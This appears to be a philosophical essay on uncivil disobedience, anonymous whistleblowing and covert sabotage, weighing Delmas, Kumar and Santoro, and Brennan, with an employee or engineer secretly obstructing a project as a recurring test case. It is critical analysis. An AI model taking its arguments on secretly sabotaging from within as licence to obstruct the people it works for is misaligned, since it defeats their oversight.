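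Delmas also denies a general right to uncivil disobedience. Several liberals defend a moral right to civil disobedience that, like freedom of speech, protects people even when their cause is mistaken. She thinks a pluralist society needs that right but does not extend it to uncivil acts, which can impose heavier burdens on others. Earlier, in Schwartzberg's volume, she allowed that the right to political participation might protect some peaceful and communicative uncivil acts, such as hunger strikes. That protection would not have covered secret interference.

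The difference matters when people act on a misreading of the evidence. A protester who blocks a road can still say that she had a right to protest, but an engineer who secretly damages a system can't claim a similar right, so his act has to be justified on its own merits.

### The burglary that exposed COINTELPRO

In 1971 a group calling itself the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI broke into one of the bureau's offices, stole more than a thousand classified documents and gave them to reporters. The *Washington Post* ran a front-page story based on them. The FBI then ended COINTELPRO, its unconstitutional secret programme against domestic political groups.

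The burglars did not fit Rawls's account of civil disobedience, because they concealed both the act and their names. Delmas describes them as radical peace activists who distrusted the government and did not think of themselves as showing fidelity to law. Yet the rule of law binds officials as well as citizens, and the burglars' secret crime helped to stop a powerful agency from breaking the law. This counts against the liberal claim that disobedience must be civil to avoid undermining the rule of law. A covert act can strengthen the rule of law even when the people responsible have no particular wish to do so.

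Delmas is right to claim only that such cases "complicate" the liberal argument. One success refutes the claim that covert acts never support the rule of law, but it doesn't show how often they do. Burglaries that turn up nothing, or that expose an innocent person to danger, rarely become famous. People planning a burglary also can't know how it will turn out, so a fair judgement must rest on what they had good reason to expect.

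Although the burglars stayed hidden, what they found became public. Reporters could examine the documents, readers could make up their own minds, and the FBI had to answer for what it had done. If the burglars had burned the files instead, they might have hindered the programme for a while, but citizens would have learned nothing about it and nobody would have called on the FBI to stop. The case is therefore good evidence for anonymous disclosure, for which Delmas has a separate and more detailed theory, but much weaker evidence for secretly obstructing or damaging something.

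### Avoiding arrest and trial

Even someone who admires the burglars might think they should have turned themselves in. Delmas thinks philosophers have framed this issue badly by focusing on punishment. Most people arrested at protests never stand trial, because prosecutors or judges drop minor charges. If civility required accepting a sentence, it would oddly follow that only people accused of serious offences could be fully civil.

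Delmas's broader idea of non-evasion covers the whole encounter with the authorities. Civil disobedients risk arrest by acting in public, and they submit to it or resist only passively, for instance by going limp. In jail they give their names and cooperate with booking, and later they appear in court and behave properly. Anyone who runs, hides or fails to turn up is acting uncivilly, but she treats whether they are also acting wrongly as a separate question.

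Delmas gives several reasons that can justify evasion. Some help is impossible without it. A doctor who provides abortions where they are illegal, for example, has to hide her clinic from the police. Some penalties are far too harsh, as when activists against an animal-testing firm went to federal prison for supporting other people's protests online. And some courts don't deserve deference. At a trial in Chicago in 1969, the Black Panther leader Bobby Seale kept interrupting to demand a lawyer, and the judge had him gagged and shackled.

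These reasons don't all last equally long. The doctor needs secrecy for as long as she has patients. A leaker needs it until the documents are out. After that, it mainly protects him, so he has to give another reason for staying hidden, and the risk of an excessive prison sentence would be a good one. But Delmas's examples of harsh treatment involve criminal charges and unfair trials, so they offer less support to someone who wants to avoid only dismissal or a lawsuit.

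### Whether uncivil acts backfire

Critics also say that uncivil acts hurt the causes they are supposed to help. The best-known evidence comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They found that the nonviolent ones were about twice as likely to succeed. Nonviolent campaigns attract more participants, and they give soldiers and police more reason to change sides.

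Delmas, in *Uncivil disobedience in an uncivil society* (2021), points out that this evidence is about violence, and that many uncivil acts are nonviolent. "Deep Throat", the source who helped the *Washington Post* report on the Watergate scandal, did not create sympathy for President Nixon by staying anonymous. *Uncivil (nonviolent) protest, communal participation, and non-participation*, a chapter on the South African activist Steve Biko, also separates incivility from violence, and treats uncivil but nonviolent protest as one of two main elements in Biko's account of just struggle.

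In her 2026 book, Delmas also questions Chenoweth and Stephan's data. They studied only campaigns to overthrow a regime, expel an occupier or win independence, so their results may not apply to people who want a law changed. Their sample leaves out nonviolent movements that governments crushed before anyone noticed them, and some of the campaigns they counted as nonviolent had violent elements. Chenoweth has since found that the success rate of nonviolent resistance fell steeply after 2006.

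These are good reasons not to assume that secrecy backfires, but they aren't evidence that it works. The example of Deep Throat concerns a leak, and Delmas offers no comparable example of secret slowdowns or damage inside an organisation.

Delmas argues more convincingly that success depends on the aim. People who hide a migrant succeed if the migrant is safe, whatever the public thinks. By the same reasoning, an employee who wants to delay a project succeeds if it is late. But if managers discover the sabotage, they may stop trusting colleagues who raise the same concerns openly. The saboteur has to weigh that harm even if he never wanted to persuade anybody.

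### Damage to civic bonds

The remaining objection is based on civic friendship, some degree of restraint and good faith that liberals think citizens of a democracy owe each other. On this view, uncivil acts destroy the trust that lets people with different values live together.

Delmas answers that some uncivil acts, such as leaks about government wrongdoing, probably don't damage civic friendship. She then argues that damaging it can sometimes be right. She has in mind a society that publicly promises everyone equal status but in practice denies it to some people, without recognising that it does so. For those people, civic friendship is already an illusion. A riot or an angry disruption can make this visible to everyone else when a polite march may not. She thinks such a protest can have value even if it fails, because it fittingly expresses anger and distrust and shows solidarity with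 others in the same position.

The political theorist Juliet Hooker is less hopeful. According to the introduction to Schwartzberg's volume, she doubts that a dominant group will understand the message and warns that the authorities may respond to marginalised protesters with disproportionate violence.

This part of Delmas's case gives little support to covert resistance, whoever is right about riots. An act can expose a false promise of equality only if people notice it, and no one sees a message in secret damage that passes for an accident. The argument is also about people whom society excludes. A well-paid engineer who objects to a company's plans may be acting for others, but she usually can't claim that her fellow citizens have denied her a voice.

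### The constraints on an uncivil act

Delmas acknowledges that she does not give a complete set of conditions that would settle every case, but she does set limits. In Schwartzberg's volume, she defends only uncivil acts that respect other people's basic interests in staying alive and unharmed, deciding for themselves what to live by, and being able to rely on a settled system of rights. These limits apply to goals as well as methods. They rule out even gentle attempts to take away other people's rights, as well as recklessness with strangers' lives in pursuit of a good cause.

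The legal scholar Amna Akbar objects to the third interest. A secure system of rights may protect an unequal distribution of wealth and power, so a resister who has to respect that system may be unable to challenge the injustice that matters most. The objection is serious for movements that want to remake the legal order. It has less force when someone wants a company to obey existing law or stop endangering the public.

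An uncivil act must also pursue a worthy end by proportionate means, and effectiveness alone does not justify it. Delmas compares two armed groups in the American South. The Deacons for Defense and Justice carried guns to protect civil rights workers whom the authorities would not protect, and used force only against people who tried to harm them. The Ku Klux Klan's violence was also effective, but was excessive and served a horrifying end.

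For acts that cause harm, Delmas draws on the ethics of self-defence. Avia Pasternak has extended this ethics to force that protesters use to protect people's basic interests. The act must be necessary, meaning that no less harmful option would avert the threat, and the harm it causes must not be excessive compared with the harm it prevents. To judge whether an act is necessary, people have to consider how likely it is to work and whom else it might hurt. During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, some demonstrators threw tear gas canisters back at the police, while others put them out with water. Anyone who had water at hand would find it harder to claim that throwing the canister was necessary.

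Resisters must also take care in carrying out the act. In 1983 members of the environmental group Earth First! drove metal spikes into trees in Oregon to stop loggers from felling them. A spike can shatter a saw and injure the person using it, so the activists anonymously announced what they had done and marked some of the trees with yellow ribbons. Whether the warning made the risk acceptable is debatable, but an employee who secretly introduces a fault and lets colleagues rely on the system gives them no such warning.

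Finally, sincere belief is not enough to justify uncivil disobedience. Many of the people who stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 believed they were saving democracy from a stolen election. Delmas denies that this justified them, because the election had not threatened their basic interests, many of them wanted revenge, and they had ready access to evidence that their central belief was false. She cites the philosopher Helen Frowe's view that a person may defend herself on the basis of a reasonable mistake, but the rioters' mistake was unreasonable because they could easily have checked.

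## When secret disclosure is justified

Delmas holds that each kind of uncivil act needs its own ethics. Her 2015 paper *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* develops one for leaks of state secrets in democracies such as the United States. She thinks a leak in a dictatorship needs no special justification. The Soviet Union made it illegal to criticise the regime, but that did not make it wrong for Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn to tell the world about the Gulag. In a democracy the ban on leaking has moral weight, so she asks first what wrong a leaker commits and then what could outweigh it.

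### What is wrong with leaking a state secret

Critics usually say that leakers break a promise, betray their country or put people in danger. Delmas thinks none of these complaints identifies what is wrong with leaking as such.

She accepts that officials who handle secrets have a serious duty of confidentiality. But how far a promise binds depends partly on what the person promised. A gangster who has sworn to keep quiet about his boss's murders does not have to keep his word, and an official's duty of secrecy can likewise give way to a duty to report abuse. Disloyalty doesn't explain what is wrong with leaking either, because it depends on the leaker's motives. Two people can leak the same secret, one out of love for the country and the other out of contempt for it, and it would be odd to condemn only one of the leaks.

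Delmas takes harm more seriously. A leak can expose an undercover agent, weaken national security or damage trust in government. But the leaker can remove names, and governments often exaggerate the danger. When Daniel Ellsberg gave the *New York Times* the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, officials said the leak would endanger troops, but no evidence ever supported that claim. She thinks a loss of trust is regrettable only if the institution deserved that trust.

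Delmas herself explains the wrong of leaking by treating the leaker as a kind of vigilante. Ordinary vigilantes use force against criminals and so take over the work of the police. Traitors and spies, on an account she borrows from the legal scholar Youngjae Lee, undermine the institutions a state needs to protect itself. Government whistleblowers instead cross the boundaries around state secrets to challenge how the state allocates or uses power, including its power to decide what stays secret. Delmas calls this "political vigilantism". On her view, the wrong is a breach of the moral duty to respect the state's allocation of power, and this duty is weightiest in a democracy because citizens have settled that allocation together.

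When Delmas calls a leak "vigilante," she means only that it is wrong unless something outweighs the duty it breaches, even though the word sounds like a condemnation. On her account, a leak can wrong the public even if nobody gets hurt, because one official has overruled the government that voters chose and gave authority over secrets.

### Delmas's three conditions

Delmas's "subject condition" requires that the leak reveal something the state is hiding, either serious wrongdoing or programmes and policies that the public ought to know about and debate. The second possibility is more permissive because the hidden policy need not be illegal or even wrong. For example, Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst who gave WikiLeaks more than 750,000 documents, revealed among other things a count of the dead in Iraq and Afghanistan. Keeping a count was not wrong, but the White House had denied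 having one.

The obvious objection is that Manning had no authority to decide what the public ought to know. Governments control secrets so that individual employees don't make that decision. Delmas replies that laws in general are also meant to settle matters for us, yet we think people may judge for themselves when a law is objectionable. She adds that past leakers have mostly responded to gaps in public knowledge that hardly anyone disputes, and that deluded leakers who meet her other two conditions pose risks that are "next to null". This is too optimistic, because an official can raise a concern with her superiors, edit the documents carefully and still have misunderstood them.

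Under the "act condition", people should generally try lawful ways of making the information public before they leak it, unless they have reason to think these would be useless. Manning told a superior that Iraqi police had detained people for printing literature about government corruption, and the superior told her to drop it. Delmas treats her report to the superior as a sign of good faith, but not as enough to justify the leak.

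Under the "minimize harms condition", the whistleblower must take serious precautions, such as removing the names of people at risk and choosing recipients who will handle the material responsibly. Manning met this condition less well. According to the prosecution, the diplomatic cables she leaked identified people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence. Delmas concludes that this lapse may weaken the justification for the leak but does not necessarily defeat it, given how much the public learned.

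As that verdict shows, she treats the three conditions as constraints that apply other things being equal, and she says explicitly that they are not necessary and sufficient. A leaker who fails to meet one may still be justified, and one who meets all three has a strong case but is not certain to be justified.

### What Delmas says about anonymity

None of the three conditions requires leakers to give their names or stand trial. Delmas grants that accepting punishment can show sincerity and help people see a crime as a message. But a leak already addresses the public, so it needs less help being seen that way than a trespass does. Leakers can also prove their commitment in other ways, as Edward Snowden did by choosing a life in exile or prison.

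She discusses anonymous leaks only briefly, at the end of the paper. She notes that most accounts of civil disobedience treat anonymity as self-defeating because it makes people suspicious of the lawbreaker's motives and obscures the message. She denies that this is true of government whistleblowing. She writes that anonymous whistleblowing is "morally justifiable" because whistleblowers risk so much, including retaliation, the end of their careers, long prison sentences and harm to their families.

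Delmas's claim is limited. She does not say that leaking anonymously is better than leaking openly, or that any fear of consequences justifies hiding. Nor does she discuss how anonymity affects the people the leaker accuses or colleagues who fall under suspicion. The risk of prison also doesn't answer the objection she started from. It explains why a leaker would want to hide and why we shouldn't blame her for it, but it doesn't help readers who wonder whether the leaker is telling the truth.

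### Truth, motive and public interest

Kumar and Santoro come closer to answering those readers in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*. They too focus mainly on people who reveal government secrets, and they set three conditions for a justified disclosure.

To be justified, a secret disclosure must first satisfy "communicative constraints". It should be as informative as possible for its audience, it must contain nothing the whistleblower knows to be false, and she must have adequate evidence for all of it. These rules are meant to exclude manipulation as well as lies. Suppose an engineer leaks a genuine memo about a model's failed safety test but withholds a later memo about her colleagues' fix for the fault. She has misled the public even though everything she released is true.

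The whistleblower must also have the right kind of intent. Kumar and Santoro consider it too strict to demand pure motives, so they propose a "harm test", which a disclosure passes if the whistleblower expects it to harm her more than it benefits her. She can meet this test even if she resents her boss or hopes to benefit.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer thinks that leaking under her own name carries a 30% chance of costing her $500,000, an expected loss of $150,000. She owns shares in a rival company and expects the leak to raise their value by $20,000. She passes the test because she expects to lose more than she gains.

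If she leaks anonymously and the chance of losing the money drops to 2%, her expected loss is only $10,000 and she fails the test, although the documents, the shares and her reasons are the same. Kumar and Santoro defend anonymous disclosure, so they can hardly want a test that makes a leak harder to justify when the leaker is better protected. She could avoid the problem by selling the shares, because someone who gains nothing passes as long as she runs any risk. Even so, the test seems better for helping outsiders judge whether a leaker is sincere than for deciding whether she acted rightly.

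Kumar and Santoro themselves say the test is not sufficient. A whistleblower can take great personal risk and achieve nothing, for instance by reporting corruption to a committee whose members are involved in it. Someone else may act purely out of revenge and still bring criminals to justice. So they add a third requirement, that the disclosure serve the public interest. It does so when it reveals an injustice, or a violation of a civil or political right, that the people affected did not know about.

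Delmas doesn't list truth or evidence among her conditions, although a leak of false information could hardly remedy public ignorance. Kumar and Santoro don't list precautions against harm, so an accurate, well-documented leak that exposes an innocent informant could satisfy all their requirements. A sensible standard would combine the two theories' conditions. Delmas's subject condition also covers policies that are secret but not unjust more clearly than Kumar and Santoro's theory does.

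The political theorist Rahul Sagar objects to both the leaker's secrecy and her confidence in her own judgement. He argues that nobody elected or appointed her to release the information, so she ought to identify herself and let the public, and perhaps a jury, examine her motives. Kumar and Santoro reply that if the law gives her no protection, she may have to choose between leaking anonymously and staying silent. They think the leak is better when it serves the public interest and rests on proper evidence.

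Sagar also argues that a leaker rarely knows why officials made a decision or what will happen if it becomes public. Kumar and Santoro answer that everyone acts on incomplete information, and that clear evidence of a crime or a gross violation of rights can be enough to justify disclosure. This is a good answer for someone with proof of a crime, but it helps much less when the secret is a disputed judgement about risk, because whether anyone did wrong may depend on the missing context.

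### Snowden under each theory

Snowden, a former CIA employee working as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), did not try to complain up the chain of command before he leaked. But Delmas thinks Snowden satisfied the act condition, because four NSA whistleblowers had already tried lawful methods. One of them, Thomas Drake, complained to his superiors, to two inspectors general and to the intelligence committees of Congress. He later gave unclassified information to a newspaper reporter. The government charged him under the Espionage Act but dropped those charges just before trial, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

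Snowden had evidence that official channels would fail, and Delmas thinks he had good reason to expect arrest before he could warn anyone. Few employees of a young company have that kind of evidence. A vague feeling that management won't listen is a much weaker excuse for skipping the lawful options.

Snowden also does well on Delmas's other conditions. Courts disagreed about whether the surveillance was legal, but she argues that this doesn't weaken his case, since the public could not debate a programme it had never heard of. He gave the files to journalists, including Glenn Greenwald of the *Guardian*, Barton Gellman of the *Washington Post* and the filmmaker Laura Poitras, instead of publishing them himself, and the news organisations edited them carefully. He would also pass the harm test easily, because he expected exile or prison and said that he had not tried to enrich himself.

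Liberals who are less strict about publicity, such as Brownlee, reach a similar verdict for a different reason, which is that Snowden identified himself as the source in June 2013. Ikkevold's *Civil disobedience for an age of total surveillance* (2014) starts from the textbook definition and finds that Snowden's revelations can fit it, but rejects the idea that disobedience is legitimate only if the person accepts punishment. *Charting Dissent* classifies whistleblowing as a form of civil dissent separate from both civil disobedience and conscientious objection.

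All of them can agree that he had to copy the files secretly. They disagree about how to judge him if he had taken the journalists' advice and stayed anonymous. On the relaxed liberal view, he would not have been a civil disobedient, because he would never have answered for what he did. Delmas says the leak would still have been justified. A liberal could accept this and call the anonymous leak justified but uncivil. They would still disagree about whether a leaker who has got the documents out safely owes it to the public to come forward in person, and that depends on what anonymity achieves and whom it hurts.

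### The case for staying hidden

Whistleblowers risk retaliation, though nobody has measured the risk well. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers a random sample of 30 whistleblowers from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57% (the ranges reflect cases with missing information). Only four are known to have sought anonymity, and two of them, Manning and Reality Winner, lost it. Because the lists favour famous cases, they probably include too few anonymous sources and may not show how employers treat ordinary whistleblowers.

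The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* compares surveys of federal employees from 1992 and 2010. In both years, about a third of those who believed others had identified them as the source of a report perceived threats or reprisals. The surveys did not confirm these perceptions, but the results suggest that even employees covered by whistleblower laws have reason to hide their identity.

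Following the official procedure doesn't always protect an employee. *Don't blow the whistle!* (Martin, 2025) describes Richard Boyle, an Australian tax official who reported oppressive debt collection to his managers, then the tax ombudsman, then the media. The tax office stopped the practice but dismissed him, and he faced criminal charges. A judge ruled that the whistleblower law protected his disclosure but not his earlier collection of the evidence.

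Martin also argues that whistleblowers who give their names draw public attention away from the wrongdoing. People hear more about Snowden and Manning than about what they revealed, whereas nearly all the coverage of the Panama Papers and Paradise Papers, two leaks of financial records from unnamed sources, was about the records. But both of those leaks had large teams of journalists behind them, and Martin acknowledges that no systematic study has compared how effective leaking and open whistleblowing are.

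There is also a case for disclosing openly. According to the Society of Professional Journalists' *The Whistleblower Project*, going public often makes whistleblowers more effective and better protected from retaliation, because allies can gather around them, though it also ruins professional relationships. Sources who try to stay anonymous may be worse off if they are identified than if they had come forward openly. *Whistle-blowers face retaliation* reports that, in a survey of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct, about 8% said they had experienced retaliation. Anonymous reporters who were later identified appeared more likely to face it than those who had complained openly.

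Many employees still prefer to remain anonymous. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that about 52% of American reports in a 2025 benchmark by the compliance company NAVEX were anonymous. The benchmark covered more than two million reports from over 4,000 organisations worldwide. Most of these people used a hotline their employer had set up, which is very different from giving secrets to a newspaper. Even so, requiring sources to give their names would stop some of them from speaking up.

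### What others lose when the source is unknown

An anonymous source is harder to question, and experiments suggest investigators take anonymous reports less seriously. In *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*, 79 heads of internal audit and their deputies read reports of false accounting from either an anonymous or a named source. They rated the anonymous reports significantly less credible.

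A better-known but less trustworthy experiment found the same pattern. Hunton and Rose (2011), in *Effects of Anonymous Whistle-Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats on Investigations*, gave a hypothetical fraud allegation to 83 experienced members of corporate audit committees. They varied whether the source was anonymous and how much the allegation threatened the member's own reputation. The members were willing to spend an average of about $24,000 investigating an anonymous complaint and $40,000 investigating a named one, according to strategy+business. The researchers interpreted this to mean that anonymity lets directors rationalise ignoring allegations that threaten them, according to the University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010). However, Hunton's university concluded in 2014 that he had fabricated data in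 other papers, so these figures should carry little weight.

Anonymous sources may lose credibility more because investigators can't question them than because their names are missing. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* describes an online experiment in which investigators evaluated simulated exchanges with a whistleblower. The investigators found anonymous sources less credible than named ones when communication went only one way. When it went both ways, there was no statistically significant difference in credibility or in the money that investigators allocated. This suggests that answering questions can restore much of the credibility a source loses by staying anonymous, though it doesn't prove that anonymous and named sources are equally credible.

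Anonymity also hides the source's motives. The philosopher Frederick Elliston, whom Kumar and Santoro cite, argues that investigators can establish whether an accusation is true without knowing why somebody made it. That holds when the source provides a document they can authenticate, but not when she offers only her opinion that her managers are reckless.

Giving a name doesn't guarantee a pure motive either. Beri and Baker found some moral motivation in at least 87% of their cases and a grudge in at least a third, so some had both. Readers may discount a named source too heavily over a grudge that has no bearing on the documents. But motives can affect which documents a leaker selects, and authenticating those documents won't reveal what she left out.

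The people she accuses might say that they have a right to face their accuser. Berendt and Schiffner (2022) report in *Whistleblower protection in the digital age* that Elliston disagrees. He thinks they have a right to protection against false accusations, and that a proper investigation with widely published results gives them this without revealing the source. His reply depends on such an investigation taking place. If a newspaper prints an accusation and nobody follows it up, the accused can neither confront their accuser nor be cleared by a finding.

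A leak can also harm the leaker's colleagues, even if every word of it is true. When a company looks for a source, it questions people who had nothing to do with the leak and may punish the wrong one. Berendt and Schiffner point out that the content of a report can narrow the search to a few people, for example when it describes a small meeting. This conflicts with the demand for evidence, because a more specific leak is easier to verify but casts more suspicion on the few innocent people who had access to the same facts.

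### When a journalist or regulator knows the source

Many sources who seem anonymous to the public are known to someone. Berendt and Schiffner call this confidentiality and distinguish it from anonymity, where nobody can connect the person to the message. A leaker who gives her name only to a journalist or regulator can still answer their questions, explain gaps in the documents and say what she stands to gain. This largely answers the first objection, that nobody can question her.

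It deals with hidden motives less completely. The journalist can judge the source, but readers have to trust the journalist, who may want the story to be true. A regulator usually has less reason to want a scandal and may be able to obtain the company's records and look for what the leaker left out. But a regulator can also do nothing, as Boyle found with the ombudsman. Neither arrangement gives the public the direct answerability that Sagar wants or brings the leaker before a court.

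Confidential reporting can keep a whistleblower's name secret for a time while still letting others check the accusation. In 2007 Peer Jacob Svenkerud, communications director of the Norwegian national lottery, reported the chief executive's misuse of company funds to the chairman of the board. The chief executive was out within six months, and two external investigations confirmed the allegations. Svenkerud's name stayed secret for 29 months, although 17 other people knew it, according to the National Communication Association's *Whistleblowing, anonymity, and the Norwegian National Lottery* (2025). The accusation did not depend on an unknown person's word, because the chairman knew who had made it and the investigators could check the facts.

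The secrecy still had drawbacks. The chief executive spoke of an "unknown enemy", and journalists and people inside and outside the lottery tried to work out which of its 322 employees was the source. When people asked Svenkerud, he lied. He co-wrote the study, which relies heavily on his account, and one case can't show how often this happens. But it does show that suspicion can fall on the rest of the staff even when a trusted person knows the source.

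A confidant, such as a journalist, can't easily clear a wrongly accused employee, because telling the company about its mistake helps it find the leaker. Only the leaker can end the suspicion for certain. Delmas's requirement to minimise harm mainly concerns people whom the documents put at risk, but the same reasoning covers a colleague about to lose her job for a leak she had no part in. A leaker who was justified in hiding at first may then have to come forward, unless the penalty she faces is far worse than the one her colleague would suffer.

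## Secret interference as defence of others or as democratic action

A theory of whistleblowing can't justify an employee's secretly slowing a project or disabling part of it, because she discloses nothing. She needs an argument based on what the act prevents. Philosophers have defended sabotage and other obstruction in several ways, though rarely with employees in mind. Some treat it as defence of others, like tripping a mugger. Others see it as a way for citizens to take part in politics, or to make the people responsible for an injustice bear the burden of ending it.

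### When one person may harm another to protect a third

Suppose Tom's landlord announces that he is going to drive to his brother's house and break his brother's arm over an unpaid debt. He has done this sort of thing before, and Tom believes him. While the landlord looks for his coat, Tom slashes the tyres of his car, and then denies knowing how it happened.

Tom has damaged another man's property and lied to him, which would normally be wrong. But the landlord is liable to this treatment, meaning that he has lost the right to complain of it through his own conduct. A neighbour who shares the car has done nothing to lose her rights, so if she misses a hospital appointment because of the tyres, that harm counts fully against what Tom did.

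Necessity requires Tom to choose the least harmful option that would avert the attack. If he could stop the landlord just as reliably by hiding the car keys, he should leave the tyres alone. But he doesn't have to choose a gentle option that will probably fail. In an example from the philosopher Jason Brennan, a bystander sees a man shooting at children in a park. She may kill him if killing him has a 95% chance of saving the children and using a smoke screen has only a 25% chance.

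Proportionality compares the harm Tom does with the harm he prevents. Slashed tyres are a minor harm compared with a broken arm, but burning down the landlord's house to keep him at home would be excessive, even if nothing else would work. An act can therefore be necessary to prevent a harm and still be wrong, as killing someone would be if it were the only way to stop him tapping you on the shoulder.

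In this comparison, harm to a culpable attacker counts for less than harm to his victim, and the more culpable the attacker, the less harm to him counts. This is why most people think a woman may kill a man to stop him raping her, without first asking whether death is worse than rape.

Nobody would expect Tom to warn the landlord about the tyres or to give his name. This makes defence of others attractive to anyone who wants to justify covert interference, since defending someone often depends partly on secrecy.

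### Brennan's case against special immunity

Brennan (2019), in *When All Else Fails*, applies these rules to governments. He argues that whatever would justify deceiving, sabotaging or attacking a private wrongdoer would also justify doing it to an official who commits the same wrong on duty (the "moral parity thesis"). He rejects the "special immunity thesis", which gives officials, or at least democratic ones, extra protection.

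Brennan argues mainly from pairs of cases. In one, four partygoers keep beating a drunk man with bats after they have subdued him, and a bystander shoots one of them to save the man's life. In the other, the attackers are police officers with batons who have caught the man after a car chase. Many people approve of the first shooting but not the second, and Brennan asks what could explain the difference.

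The usual explanation for special immunity is that governments have authority, so citizens have a duty to obey them. Brennan thinks philosophers have never managed to show this, and that general authority would not justify special immunity anyway. Even if Americans in the 1850s had a duty to obey most federal laws, it is hard to believe that a bystander had to let an officer drag an escaped slave back to captivity. Defenders of special immunity must show that officials have authority to commit severe injustices in particular. Brennan finds no argument that does this, and concludes that parity holds by default.

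Moral parity is the claim that officials and private people are subject to the same rules. It does not specify those rules or how often real situations satisfy them, so it does not by itself permit anyone to sabotage anything. It also presupposes that people may sometimes sabotage private wrongdoers. One of Brennan's fictional heroes joins a mafia that traffics children, rises to a senior position and destroys it from within. Brennan expects readers to approve of her before he discusses the state.

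Brennan distinguishes defensive action from civil disobedience by their aims. A million people who smoke marijuana together in Washington to change the drug laws are practising civil disobedience. A woman who pepper-sprays a policeman and runs, to escape arrest for carrying a few joints, is acting defensively. She only wants to get away, so she needs no audience and has no reason to accept punishment. Brennan does not count revenge, such as beating up a mugger a year later, as defensive action, and he does not defend using violence or deceit to change laws or replace a government.

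### What Brennan says about sabotage from within

Brennan thinks defenders should generally prefer lying to theft, sabotage or destruction, and prefer those to violence, if the milder act is about as likely to succeed. He doesn't think the act has to end the threat. In his example, a woman keeps wrecking the car that a gang uses to hunt for people to attack. He thinks the few days of peace the town gets during each repair are enough to justify the damage. A saboteur who can only delay a wrong might use the same reasoning.

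He says explicitly that a person may join the military or a government bureaucracy to sabotage some of its operations. In Reason's *When Nonviolence Isn't Enough*, he writes that police told to enforce unjust laws can refuse, but that it would be better to "lie and say yes" and then not enforce them. He thinks they may do this despite their promise to obey, because a promise to one person can't cancel duties already owed to others.

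But the saboteur still has to do the rest of the job properly. Brennan imagines a post in Nazi Germany whose holder must execute Jews in the morning and send welfare cheques to mothers in the afternoon. Someone may lie to get this post and sabotage the executions, but he must still send the cheques, because he promised to and people depend on them, unless sending them would interfere with saving lives. This duty rules out a general slowdown by someone who objects to only one of his employer's projects.

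Sabotage from within also deceives people who have done nothing wrong. Brennan addresses this by varying the old example of the murderer who comes to the door looking for a victim. Five SS officers ask whether you are hiding Jews, and beside them stands a member of the resistance who wants to help. If you lie, you deceive him too. Brennan thinks you are justified in lying to the officers and at least excused for deceiving the resistance member, partly because the lie is unlikely to harm him.

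A saboteur's colleagues may spend months looking for a fault that he introduced, or lose their jobs over it. He then has to justify harming them as well as deceiving them, and they are no more liable to harm than the neighbour who needed the car.

### The trouble with letting everyone judge

In a review of *When All Else Fails*, Simone Sepe objects that Brennan considers what one person may do but not what would happen if everybody followed the same rule. Suppose an officer is using force on a man, and a passer-by who thinks this is unjust attacks the officer. A second passer-by takes the first passer-by for the criminal and attacks him. Without a shared rule about whom to believe, both passers-by may act in good faith and somebody may die. Sepe argues that deference to legitimate officials prevents such disasters, because people who disagree about justice can still agree on fair procedures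 for making decisions.

He also worries about people who pretend to have principled motives, and about trust. Voters today may suspect that politicians lie, but they regard the liars as bad politicians. If lying for a good cause became a virtue, voters would have no reason to believe even an honest politician. The same problem could arise in any organisation whose members thought it permissible to secretly sabotage its work whenever they judged it unjust.

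Brennan replies, in a post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, that people can misapply any moral theory. Someone who acts on a rule because he wrongly believes he is in the circumstances it covers has broken the rule. Brennan also argues, in the article for Reason, that people obey unjust orders far more often than they wrongly resist just ones.

The first reply fits poorly with his own book, which adopts the English common law test that a defender needs only a reasonable belief that force is necessary. Under that test, a careful person who misreads the evidence has still followed the rule correctly, so the rule itself permits the mistake. The second reply may be true of soldiers and police officers, but it leaves open how much damage the few mistaken resisters would do.

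Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because a saboteur who stays hidden claims the same permission as someone who attacks an officer in the street but never has to show that he was entitled to it. Other people can see the street attack, and a court can examine whether the attacker had good reason. If he pleads self-defence, he normally has to admit the act and explain the threat.

Brennan's argument is most convincing in an emergency, when a man may die before anyone can consult a court. It requires a severe and imminent threat, a wrongdoer who is liable to interference, and no peaceful alternative that would work about as well. He interprets "imminent" loosely, so a kidnap victim who expects her captor to kill her on the sixth day may fight back on the first. But she is already in his power, and waiting will not give her better options. When a harm is years away and depends on decisions other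 people haven't made yet, there is usually more time to try something lawful.

### Reasonable mistakes

Tom might have been wrong. Perhaps the landlord was rehearsing for a play, and his brother was never in danger. Helen Frowe, whom Delmas cites in her discussion of the Capitol riot, holds that a reasonable mistake need not make defensive force wrong. Defenders have to predict what an attacker will do and whether their response will work, using only the evidence they have.

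Brennan describes a case in which a gang member who was harassing a man reached into his own pocket for cigarettes. The man thought the gang member was reaching for a gun and shot him dead. The shooter was not convicted because his fear was reasonable.

Critics reply that someone who isn't threatening anybody has not lost any rights, however dangerous he looks. They would say that the mistaken defender acts wrongly but should be excused. If she is only excused, her victim has been wronged and may have a better claim to fight back than he would against someone who was fully justified. A point in Frowe's favour is that a rule permitting force only when the threat is real gives no guidance to a person who can't tell whether it is.

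It seems sensible to ask how far the victim created the appearance of danger. Brennan says the risk of a mistake should fall on the aggressor. The gang member had at least been harassing the man who shot him, and the landlord had announced he was going to break someone's arm. A person who has merely gone about his work has done much less to bring that risk on himself.

Whether a belief is reasonable also depends on how much time there is to check it. A man who sees someone reach into a pocket has about a second to decide whether to act. Someone who plans to interfere with a project over several months has time to look for evidence against her view and ask people who disagree, and her belief may be unreasonable if she doesn't.

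### Pasternak on people whom politics shuts out

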